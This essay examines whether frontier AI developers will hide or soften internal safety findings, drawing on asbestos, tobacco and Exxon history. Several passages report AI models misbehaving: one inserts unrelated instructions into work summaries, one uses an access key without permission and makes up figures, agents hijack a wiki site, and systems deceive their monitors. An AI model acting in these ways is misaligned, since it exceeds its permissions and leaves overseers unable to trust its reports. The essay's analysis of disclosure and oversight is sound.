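# Will AI developers suppress their own safety findings? Corporate precedents and the forces for and against secrecy

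## What it means for a company to suppress its own risk research

Companies study the dangers of their own products. Drug makers track side effects, car makers crash prototypes, and AI developers test whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network. The company normally learns the result first and then decides who else will learn it. Suppression is any act or habit that keeps such a result from outsiders who would act on it, such as regulators, customers, doctors or other firms whose products have the same fault. Asbestos and tobacco manufacturers are the best-known examples, and critics have made related charges against Exxon, General Motors and Meta.

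The same worry now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies run many of the tests on their models themselves, well before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that developers use internally, for tasks such as writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. Outsiders cannot test a model that only staff can use, as they can a public chatbot, so nearly all the evidence about it comes from the developer.

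### Definitions, and the problem of good reasons

The first definitions of suppression mostly concerned harassed scientists. *Suppression of Environmental Science* (Kuehn, 2004) collects these definitions. The International Society of Environmental Epidemiologists defines suppression as obstructing the study or release of findings for reasons other than a concern for scientific validity or objectivity. Brian Martin, who has written widely on the treatment of dissenting scientists, looks for threats to a researcher's job, funding or ability to publish. Kuehn's own definition covers pressure or restraints on scientists that prevent unwelcome data from being produced or block data that already exist.

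Kuehn's inclusion of prevention matters because the easiest way for a company to avoid a bad result is not to look for one. But the part about pressure is too narrow for companies, because a firm can keep a result to itself without pressuring anyone. For example, nobody may schedule the follow-up test, or the person who writes the summary may leave out a line.

The epidemiologists' test depends on the company's reasons, which are hard to judge from outside. In the mid-1990s a factory hired David Kern, a physician who worked for Brown University and a Rhode Island hospital, as a consultant, and he found a rare lung disease among some of its workers. When he wrote a conference abstract about it, Kuehn recounts, the company asked him not to submit it, citing a trade secrets agreement he had signed a year before his investigation began. Companies have a real interest in protecting trade secrets,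 but other doctors needed to know about the disease and had no use for the manufacturing process. Kern disguised the manufacturer and presented the paper anyway. His employer later closed the occupational health programme he directed.

AI developers have a similar and often better reason for silence. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of a developer's monitoring system could help an attacker get round it. They propose publishing high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. By that standard, a developer can withhold a finding from the public without suppressing it, but only if it tells the people who would act on it, however sensitive the material.

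### Seven forms of suppression

Suppose a company sells Ledger, a program that uses an AI model to keep the accounts of small firms. An engineer suspects that when Ledger cannot find a receipt, it sometimes makes up an entry to balance the books. The company could keep this from its customers in seven ways, ranging from least to most deceptive.

1. Not running the study. The engineer proposes a test on 2,000 sets of books with receipts missing. Her manager drops it from the plan because the launch is six weeks off and no customer has complained.
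2. Not writing it down. She runs a small version anyway and finds made-up entries in three sets of books out of every hundred. The manager asks her to give him the number by phone and to leave it out of the test log.
3. Burying it. The number goes into a 190-page technical report, inside an average over forty tasks, most of which Ledger does well.
4. Reframing it. The brochure states that Ledger completes 97% of difficult accounts correctly. The sentence is accurate, and a reader will assume that the program flags the other 3% for a human to check.
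5. Delaying it. The company promises a full account after "further validation", which takes eleven months. By then most customers have renewed their contracts.
6. Withholding it. The engineers finish a clear report on made-up entries, and the executives decide that neither the customers nor the tax authority will get a copy.
7. Denying it. A newspaper asks about false entries. A spokesman who has read the report answers that the company has no evidence of any.

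Withholding and denying are concealment, because somebody deliberately keeps the finding back or lies about it. The other five are soft suppression, which weakens, delays or prevents a finding and may involve no lie. The ranking is by degree of deception, and a less deceptive form can easily do more harm. When a company denies a finding, a court or a disgruntled employee can still bring out the report. If nobody ran the test, the most anyone can find is a line in an old planning document, and Ledger's customers go on filing false accounts.

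Each of the milder forms of suppression resembles something companies do for innocent reasons. They drop tests for lack of time, average results because readers want one figure, and validate surprising numbers before publishing them. An outsider who sees only the eleven-month wait cannot tell whether the company was suppressing the result or validating it.

Companies have suppressed their own risk research in several ways. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 works on eight industries, including tobacco, pharmaceuticals and gambling, and sorted the ways companies influence science into 19 strategies and 64 narrower tactics. The tactics include preventing "risky" research, doing it covertly so that the company can abandon it, limiting internal communication on lawyers' advice to hide knowledge of harms, controlling how unfavourable results are presented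 in print, and suppressing their publication. In one example, a mining company in Papua New Guinea understated the harm from its mine, partly by failing to measure certain variables.

Legg and colleagues found evidence that companies controlled the reporting and publication of research in all eight industries, but that they kept research secret or prevented it in only some. They warn that a gap in their table means only that they found no attempt, not that none occurred. This warning probably matters most for the milder forms, which leave few documents for historians to work from. The review also drew on works that set out to study industry influence, so although it is good evidence of the methods companies have used, it cannot show how often they use them.

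### What counts as an internal finding at an AI developer

An internal finding is a result, measurement or documented warning about risk that a company's own staff or contractors produced. At an AI developer, it may come from a test, log, email or draft paper.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, including things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report whether their internal models have improved sharply in fields such as cyber-offence, and how they score on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two public benchmarks they consider relevant to the automation of AI research. Anthropic disclosed a large leap in the hacking ability of its Mythos model before releasing it. Such findings also serve as advertising, so a company may well be less tempted to bury them.

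Tests for misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users, don't make anyone look good. Staff check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, whether its written reasoning matches what it does, and whether it can evade the software that monitors it. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to share results on evading monitoring when they show that the safeguards are weak. They also pass on a warning from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that pressure to disclose may lead a developer to examine itself less closely so that it has nothing unfavourable to report. A rule against withholding findings could therefore lead developers to run fewer studies.

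Incident logs record what models did unprompted, in training or in use. OpenAI published part of its log on 16 September 2026, in six reports of misbehaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company discovered several of the cases. On 9 August, staff found an unreleased model inserting unrelated instructions into summaries of its work, and counted 27 affected summaries. On 25 May, they found that a model answering a question about earnings in a California county had used an exposed access key without permission, then made up the figures it failed to get. The disclosure lag, the time between when a company learns of something and when the public does, was 38 days for the summaries and 114 for the access key. Neither lag shows suppression by itself, since investigations take time.

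Documented staff warnings also count as risk research, even when no measurements support them. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report published by DT Next, describes emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

Unpublished papers are the hardest of these findings to classify, because researchers everywhere abandon drafts for ordinary reasons. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* cites a Wired report that OpenAI had grown guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two members of its economics team had quit over this. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but, as the leading company in the field, had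 to build solutions as well as publish research.

### Who sees a finding first, and what gets out

The engineers who ran a test see its findings first, then their managers, then a safety team. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with the six reports, sets out the later steps for misbehaving models. Any employee may flag a case, and the company's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The staff who review a case also consider whether to make it public, and they place it on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It gives no fixed timetable for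 complex cases, which may call for a wider safety review or a warning to an outside party. The gravest findings will probably fall into this group, where the company has the most room to delay. Judgements about the risk of a whole model may go higher, to a Safety Advisory Group overseen by a board committee, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains.

A few outsiders now see some of this material. In November 2026 OpenAI began giving four organisations, including METR, working access inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

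The public mostly gets system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that because system cards accompany product releases, a developer may never report on work its models do inside the company that isn't linked to a release. They add that outsiders can hardly check what a developer writes about its internal models, and that it could understate the risks. They nevertheless think the incentive to mislead is weak, because regulators can later use written reports as evidence against the company. That argument is persuasive about false statements but less so about omissions, which leave regulators much less evidence.

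Some findings come out without the company's consent. In November 2026, Axios reported on internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their account that the most advanced internal systems gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Anthropic replied that it may slow or hold back releases even when that is costly, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements.

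### Knowing, telling and acting

Whether a company has suppressed its risk research depends only on whether it told outsiders about the danger. Arguments about corporate secrecy often confuse this with whether the company's leaders knew of the danger and whether the company did anything about it.

A company can fix a problem without disclosing it. If Ledger's makers quietly fix the fault, next year's books will be correct, but customers will never learn to check the old ones. A company can also disclose a problem before fixing it, as OpenAI now intends to do by publishing reports on misbehaviour that it has not yet fully mitigated. If a developer describes a serious risk in a system card and releases the model the same day, critics may fairly call the developer reckless, but it has not suppressed the finding.

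The emails about monitoring at OpenAI are evidence about whether the company acted on concerns. According to the employees, executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date, and no new security measures followed. A spokesman said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. If the employees are right, leaders knew and did too little, but what the company owed to anyone outside is a separate question.

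Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hijacked a dormant German wiki site, but the officials chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In that response, OpenAI did not dispute that officials knew about the hijacking. The disagreement is over whether reporting similar behaviour earlier counts as disclosing this case.

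Who knew about a finding helps distinguish one form of suppression from another, because people cannot deliberately withhold what they have never heard. But a company can still be at fault when its leaders did not know. If a manager asks for a number by phone instead of in a written report, for example, the chief executive can later say truthfully that no report reached her.

### Three views of what AI developers will do

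One view is that AI executives who learn of a grave risk will hide or deny it, because their companies face the pressures that asbestos and tobacco companies faced, with more money at stake.

Findings could also get softened or lost, as some readers of the Exxon and General Motors records believe happened at those companies. Tests can be delayed, caveats can be weakened as reports move up the company, and the public can learn of the findings late, all without anyone ordering a cover-up.

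Others hold that AI developers cannot keep a serious finding secret for long, because too many people see it, those people change employers often, and rivals and outside testers will find the same behaviour in similar models.

These views are not mutually exclusive. A developer might try to conceal its findings and fail, and leaks are a much better remedy for a withheld report than for a study that nobody ran. The views differ on six points.

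- Base rates. The famous cases are famous because they came to light and were terrible. If most companies that find a danger report it, the case for expecting concealment loses much of its support; if undiscovered cases are common, it gains.
- Lawyers. Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential requests for legal advice out of court. The question is whether developers will route risk research through their lawyers, and how much protection that would buy them.
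- Publishing. AI developers put out a great deal about their models' faults. That counts against concealment, though much less against softening, because a company can publish a hundred bad results and leave out the worst.
- Staff. Those who think secrecy will fail rely on employees who talk. Their opponents point to equity, loyalty and non-disparagement agreements, in which an employee promises not to criticise the company.
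- Law. Reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, the insiders who report danger to a regulator, the press or the public, raise the price of withholding. They may do little about a test that nobody was obliged to run.
- Outside access. Evaluators inside a developer could catch all seven forms, if they can choose what to look at and publish what they find. If the developer decides both, they will see roughly what it would have shown them anyway.

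## The case that developers will conceal: asbestos and tobacco

People who expect AI developers to hide their worst findings argue mainly from incentives. A company that learns its main product is dangerous will lose a lot of money as soon as it tells the public, but silence costs it nothing until somebody else finds out. Disclosure also helps customers who sue, because an injured customer has a much stronger claim if he can prove that the company knew of the danger.

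The fear of lawsuits also makes silence hard to end. If a firm spends two years deciding what to do about a bad result and discloses it in the third, it reveals both the danger and the delay, and everyone who bought the product in the meantime has a new grievance. The longer the firm waits, the more it stands to lose by disclosing. A delay can therefore become a cover-up that nobody intended, even if the executives aren't unusually wicked.

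Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special governance structures inside the companies would not change this. They added that the companies hold a lot of private information about the limits of their systems, the adequacy of their safeguards and the size of various risks, and that not all of them would share it voluntarily. Seven signed by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

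The signatories described a motive and an opportunity to hide findings, but did not accuse any company of hiding a particular one. The best evidence that executives will act on such a motive comes from the asbestos and tobacco industries.

### Asbestos and the Saranac mice

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers used for decades in insulation and brake linings. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

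In October 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The letter is excerpted in *Five Decades of Deceit*, a collection on an asbestos law firm's website. Simpson also mentioned that British trade magazines had run a number of articles on asbestosis, and he praised the American magazine *Asbestos* for not reprinting them. According to *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a podcast that advertises another asbestos law firm, the magazine's editor had agreed to publish nothing on the subject.

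The manufacturers soon began funding research whose publication they could control. On 20 November 1936 nine of them, including Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan, agreed to pay the Saranac Laboratory in New York State about $5,000 a year to study asbestos dust. The podcast quotes terms under which the results would be the "property of those advancing the required funds" and would be published only "if deemed desirable". The podcast comes from a law firm and is hardly neutral, but Gerrit Schepers, a physician who later directed the laboratory, confirms the main point in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995). He writes that Leroy Gardner, the laboratory's director at the time, did not have the sponsors' permission to publish.

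Gardner's team had mice breathe chrysotile, one of the main types of asbestos, for up to two years. He judged that 9 of 11 had developed tumours, about six times the rate his laboratory usually saw in mice of that kind. He reported this to Johns-Manville in 1943.

Fifty years later, experts still disagreed about what Gardner had seen. In a 1993 letter to a journal, Philip Enterline suggested that the growths were only adenomas, benign tumours that mice often get anyway. Schepers replied that most were malignant, and he printed Gardner's handwritten notes on each animal. The notes don't fit either man's reading very well. In one mouse a tumour had replaced a lobe of the lung and spread to the liver and spleen, and in another Gardner found masses scattered through the abdomen. But at least three of the nine mice had only small adenomas, and in one case he could not decide between a tumour and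 the after-effects of an abscess. He also had no unexposed mice alongside for comparison. The result was alarming, but a careful scientist would have wanted to repeat it before claiming much.

Gardner did want to repeat it. He designed a larger experiment with cancer-resistant mice and a proper control group, and asked the National Cancer Institute, a US government body, to fund it. The podcast cites a letter in which he himself advised Brown to leave cancer out of the 1943 report. He died in 1946 with his monograph on asbestos still unpublished.

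The sponsors saw the laboratory's draft before the public did. In October 1948 Keasbey & Mattison, another of the nine sponsors, wrote Brown a confidential letter thanking him for a copy of the report and his comments on it, and accepting an invitation to lunch in the Johns-Manville boardroom. Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had reviewed Gardner's manuscript, had recommended publishing it unchanged. But in 1951 Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, and two colleagues published a shortened version. It reproduced Gardner's descriptions of lung damage almost word for word but left out the mouse tumours.

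Leaving out the first study could be defended, because it had eleven mice and no controls, and its author was dead and had apparently advised caution himself. Failing to publish the next study is much harder to excuse. From 1951 the laboratory ran the experiment that Gardner had designed, with 179 mice breathing chrysotile dust and 181 unexposed. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice had lung tumours, against 5.5% of the others. By the time all the mice had died, tumours were 5.7 times as common in the exposed group. This study fixed the obvious faults of the earlier one and had a similar result. The laboratory passed the figures to its sponsor, an association of Quebec asbestos mines, and nobody published them.

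The unpublished figures mattered to workers because the mice had breathed about 5 million particles per cubic foot, which was then the recommended workplace limit. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes a wartime study of four naval shipyards that found pipe covering safe below that level, even though most of the men had less than five years' exposure and asbestos diseases usually take much longer to appear. Doctors who relied on the shipyard study could not have known that a laboratory in New York State held evidence against it.

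Schepers had experienced the secrecy himself. In 1949 he visited Saranac for the South African government and found slides of Gardner's mice and a file on eleven Quebec asbestos workers with cancer. He then went to Quebec and mentioned the eleven cases to the medical directors of two asbestos companies. The directors knew of six lung cancers among their current workers but had never heard of these cases, which a lawyer for the mine owners had carried to Saranac by hand. When Schepers got back, the slides were gone and Vorwald reproached him for talking. Brown asked him to withdraw his report to his own government, then flew to South Africa to try to retrieve it.

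This is one man's account, written 45 years later, and he was defending Gardner's reputation and perhaps his own. A court entrusted Gardner's notes to him, and they support the tumour figures. The evidence for the missing slides and Brown's flight is mainly his word.

The manufacturers' letters came out because Simpson had kept copies in a company vault, in a file that the podcast says was labelled "DUST". About 6,000 documents surfaced in 1977, when workers were already suing, and lawyers built later cases on them. Other Saranac records emerged through subpoenas. Gardner's tumour figures were therefore not disclosed for more than thirty years.

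*The silence* (Lilienfeld, 1991) concluded that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers systematically developed and then suppressed information about cancer. Lilienfeld blames the delay in warnings for the exposure of millions of workers and hundreds of thousands of deaths. It is hard to know how many of those deaths earlier publication would have prevented. Britain's chief inspector of factories reported in 1947 that 13.2% of people with asbestosis had developed lung or pleural cancer, ten times the share among people with silicosis, another dust disease. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of lung cancer deaths in asbestos workers (cited in *Pott and the prospects for prevention*). Governments and employers were slow to act on these findings too. But the companies' silence denied workers in the 1940s a warning that nobody else could yet give them.

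### Tobacco

Cigarette makers began from a different position, because outside scientists had already published much of the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed that research for the company and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In December the heads of several cigarette companies met in New York and took advice from a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said they believed cigarettes were not injurious to health and promised joint research into the question.

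In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that by 1953 the tobacco companies had recognised a need for "concerted action", and that in the 1950s they began a joint campaign to deny a link between smoking and disease that their own documents acknowledged. They concealed that their own experts were convinced by the studies Teague had read, but they could not conceal the hazard itself, since anyone could read them.

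The tobacco companies' research on nicotine is closer to the Saranac case. In 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company hoped to replace nicotine with a similar chemical that would have the same effect on the brain but do less harm to the heart. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, which the US government submitted in Kessler's case, DeNoble said he could not discuss the laboratory with colleagues for its first two years. Staff brought the rats in at night or in the very early morning.

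In his main experiment, each rat had a tube into a vein and two levers, one that delivered a dose of nicotine and one that did nothing. The rats pressed the nicotine lever repeatedly, and pressed it more often when the researchers reduced the dose. A drug that blocks nicotine in the brain stopped them, but one that blocks it only in the rest of the body did not, so they were pressing for its effect on the brain. Other researchers had published at least three studies of rats dosing themselves, but these had used food as an inducement, which made the results hard to interpret.

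DeNoble explained to senior managers that self-dosing alone doesn't make a drug addictive. Nicotine was also a weak reinforcer, meaning that rats would work for it but not as hard as for cocaine. Self-dosing is one sign of addictiveness, however, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a US government agency, used the same procedure to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

Late in 1982 DeNoble presented the work to executives in New York. Ross Millhiser, who DeNoble believed was president or chief executive of Philip Morris USA, asked the only question. He put the argument from incentives plainly, asking why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever".

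The company at first let DeNoble submit a paper on the experiment, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it for September 1983. In July his superiors, Jim Charles and Thomas Osdene, told him to withdraw it. DeNoble thinks Charles told him that head office found the work sensitive and the timing wrong. Managers also stopped him from presenting it at a conference. But they encouraged him to publish one study, which found that rats behaved no differently after the researchers took their nicotine away. In a memo recommending DeNoble for promotion, Charles called that result the "most important" for the company and the industry, since withdrawal symptoms were then a classic sign of a dependence-forming drug.

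This difference in treatment is better evidence of concealment than the withdrawn paper alone. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep animal research private, but those reasons would have applied to the reassuring study too.

In January 1984 DeNoble's managers told him to expand his work. On 5 April Charles told him to turn off the equipment, stop the experiments and kill the animals. DeNoble was told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. When he and his colleague Paul Mele presented some of the work at a scientific meeting the next year, a company lawyer wrote to remind him of the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, which had no end date. He testified that the letter frightened him.

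DeNoble was recalling events from twenty years earlier, at a company that had shut his laboratory. Documents support him on some of the important points. The promotion memo records that Charles's department had restricted reports of his work to directors and vice presidents because the work was sensitive, and the 1986 letter exists. Philip Morris USA and its co-defendants answered in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the government had not met the specific requirements of the racketeering law under which it had sued.

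Philip Morris also put sensitive research abroad. In September 1983 DeNoble's superiors discussed moving his work on acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke that seemed to strengthen nicotine's effect, to a company laboratory in Switzerland. They told him they didn't want people to misinterpret the work if it got out. The move never happened, but the company already had a laboratory in Germany, the Institut für Biologische Forschung (INBIFO). *Sidestream cigarette smoke effects on cardiovascular responses in conscious rats* describes it as a secret site where Philip Morris tested the smoke that drifts off the burning end of a cigarette. This makes up most of the smoke that bystanders breathe, and gram for gram it proved two to six times as toxic as the smoke that smokers inhale.

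In one report on this drifting smoke, rats exposed to it still had shaggy fur and whistling breath the next morning, while rats that had breathed ordinary smoke had recovered. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*, drawing on work by Diethelm and colleagues, reports that a consultant, Ragnar Rylander, discussed the findings in a letter to Osdene, the research director who had told DeNoble to withdraw his paper.

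Two insiders at another company did a lot to bring the industry's records into the open. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Louisville law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of its documents. In 1994 they reached Congress, the press and a researcher at the University of California. Among them was a 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel described nicotine as addictive, so the disclosure lag was about 31 years. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's head of research until it dismissed him in 1993, told CBS that Brown & Williamson's chief executive had misled Congress about nicotine. CBS held the interview back in 1995 for fear of a lawsuit and broadcast it in February 1996. Brown & Williamson sued both men and disputed Wigand's account.

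In August 2006, Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had broken federal racketeering law, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She found that they had made false and deceptive statements about the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness, "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke, and the manipulation of nicotine, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. She found fraud in most of the areas that the government alleged, and an appeals court upheld much of the ruling in 2009. Before the trial, she had sanctioned Philip Morris over lost evidence and found eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" at fault, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

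### What made concealment last

The small number of people who knew only partly explains the secrecy. DeNoble's laboratory had three or four staff besides him, and his reports went to a short list. But at Saranac, by Schepers's account, at least ten people knew about tumours in asbestos-exposed mice by the mid-1950s, including doctors, lawyers and a statistician. Schepers took over the laboratory and had the final figures from the 1951 study. He urged Vorwald to publish them and reported them to the sponsors, but did not publish them himself. DeNoble had sent his draft to an outside scientist, Jack Henningfield, and the journal's reviewers had read it. The story still did not come out until 1994, when DeNoble testified to Congress.

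AI developers seem worse placed to limit the number of people who know. Axios had more than two dozen sources for its report on unreleased systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. But in the Saranac case, the number of people who knew mattered less than the fact that nearly all of them depended on the companies for money or position, and that they held different pieces of the evidence. The Quebec company doctors counted cancers among current employees, while the lawyer collected the cases of retired men.

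Control of publication did more to keep findings secret. Under the Saranac contract, the results belonged to the companies that paid for them, and DeNoble needed approval from his managers and the legal department before he could submit a paper. AI developers have the same power over their staff's findings. Their control may be greater in one respect, because outsiders cannot run their own tests on a model that only staff can use, at least until its release. The asbestos companies could not stop other scientists from buying mice and asbestos, and in 1957 Lynch published his own finding of lung tumours in exposed mice.

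Both industries also held their members to a common policy. Nine asbestos companies shared one laboratory and one set of publication terms, and the cigarette makers created a joint research committee and a common public position. These arrangements lasted as long as no company gained by leaving. According to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*, Kessler found that the Liggett Group withdrew in 1997 and helped federal and state officials with their investigations. Liggett had only 2.4% of the US market, so it had less to protect than Philip Morris.

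AI developers have no joint laboratory that owns their safety results, and a company that exposed a rival's dangerous model might win the rival's customers. But cigarette makers were also rivals, and they saw that an admission by one would hurt them all. If a serious fault turned out to be common to every advanced model, AI developers would have a similar reason to keep quiet together. Of the conditions that favored concealment in asbestos and tobacco, this shared motive is the one least present among AI developers today, and it could change fastest.

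The companies also kept researchers tied to them. Vorwald, who never published the results, worked for almost three decades as a defence expert for asbestos companies. DeNoble was bound by a lifelong confidentiality agreement. Similarly, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* said in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements at AI companies kept its signatories from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. It added that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. DeNoble was in a similar position, since nothing in his account suggests that the law required Philip Morris to publish his rat research.

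Finally, the harm from asbestos and tobacco was slow. A pipe coverer could feel well for decades after breathing the dust, and a smoker's lung cancer looked like anyone else's, so neither could easily trace the illness to a company's decision. Some AI failures are easier to detect. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers leaves evidence on machines the developer does not own, and the victim may notice within days. Warnings about what a model might do later are much closer to the asbestos and tobacco cases. If staff found that a model could evade its monitors, no outsider would have been hurt yet, and nobody outside the company would have much reason to ask about it.

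## The case that findings will be softened or lost: Exxon and General Motors

Keeping a finding secret takes work. The asbestos makers needed a contract that gave them ownership of the results, and Philip Morris had to withdraw a paper, close a laboratory and warn its former psychologist not to talk. These steps left letters and witnesses that later helped lawyers prove what the companies had done.

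A company can often avoid most of the damage from a bad result with much less effort. It can publish the result in a journal and tell newspaper readers something more reassuring. It can record a dangerous fault as a nuisance, so that nobody treats it as urgent. Or it can, even unintentionally, spread the evidence over so many departments that nobody sees enough of it to be alarmed.

People who expect AI developers to soften or lose their findings can accept the whole argument from incentives. Executives fear bad results, but they also fear getting caught, and describing a danger too gently may not break any law. Softening is also easier for staff to accept. An engineer who would refuse to deny a test result may well agree to call it preliminary. If this view is right, outright concealment should be rare, and most findings should reach the public late, toned down or in pieces.

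### Exxon's climate research

In 2015 journalists at InsideClimate News published internal Exxon memos about global warming, and critics accused the company of hiding what it knew. ExxonMobil, formed by Exxon's 1999 merger with Mobil, rejected the charge. It listed more than fifty peer-reviewed articles that its scientists had written since 1983, posted some of the memos itself and challenged people to read them all. Supran and Oreskes (2017) took up the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, which compared the memos and articles with the company's newspaper advertisements.

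In 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, showed the company's Management Committee a graph of the warming to expect if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled by 2050. From about 1979 to 1982 Exxon's research arm ran three major projects on global warming. Staff reported in a 1979 internal study that, according to the most widely held theory, burning fossil fuels at the current rate would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". They also stressed that climate models were very uncertain.

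A 1982 Exxon briefing gave a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. It warned that if the Antarctic ice sheet melted, the sea could rise by about five metres and flood Florida and Washington. It also said that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, that scientists were unlikely to detect any before 1995, and that it was premature to change the world's energy use much in the meantime. Exxon's research projects ended in the early 1980s amid budget cuts, but the company kept publishing. Haroon Kheshgi, a scientist who joined in 1986, co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed papers that Supran and Oreskes examined.

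Supran and Oreskes sorted 187 documents into four groups by how easily the public could see them. They judged whether each document's writers accepted or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people, serious, and solvable. They counted doubts about whether the earth was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubts about whether people were the cause as reasonable up to 1995, because those were the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, first reached each conclusion. One of them rated every document, and both independently rated a sample of 36, agreeing on 89% of the overall ratings for whether warming was real and human-caused.

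The advertisements were "advertorials" that Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, paid to run on the opinion page of the *New York Times*. In the table below, the first percentage is out of only the documents that took a position, and the second is out of all documents.

| Type of document | Number | Accepted that warming is real and human-caused | Doubted that it could be solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 83% | 3% |
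| Other publications, including speeches and reports | 47 | 66% | 19% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 80% | 9% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 12% | 64% |

The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for early doubts. Without it, only 3 of the 18 documents that took a position accepted human-caused warming outright, while 11 combined acceptance with doubt and 4 expressed only doubt. People inside the company usually discussed both the likely warming and the uncertainty, while the advertorials mostly gave only the uncertainty. The last column is weaker evidence because whether a climate treaty would cost too much is partly a question of policy, on which a company may hold an opinion. Supran and Oreskes concede that technical evidence alone cannot settle it.

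Timing also complicates the comparison, because nearly all the internal documents date from before 1990 and the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. It is fairer to compare the advertorials with the published papers, which the company's scientists were still writing during those years. Kheshgi contributed to the chapter of the UN panel's 1995 report that found a "discernible human influence on global climate". In 1997 alone, Mobil ran nine advertorials that expressed doubt. In one, it told readers that scientists still did not know what role man-made gases might play in warming.

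Some advertorials went beyond selective emphasis. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran one titled "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who produced the data, called the company's use of them "very misleading" because one patch of ocean could not represent the whole planet.

Far more people saw the advertorials than the papers. Half of the company's peer-reviewed papers had at most 21 citations, while the *Times* had millions of readers. The difference in tone was deliberate. By 1988–89 Exxon's communications plan included the aim to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

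In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of the company's forecasts. They found 16 projections of global temperature in seven internal memos and five published papers from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues. One of the 12 appeared in the 1982 briefing, which Exxon marked proprietary and circulated widely among its managers.

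Ten of the 16 projections matched the warming that followed, within statistical error. Twelve matched after Supran and colleagues corrected for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the forecasters had assumed and the actual ones. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which a perfect forecast scores 100% and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72%, while the three forecasts the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. The projection Black showed in 1977 did badly because it forecast too much warming.

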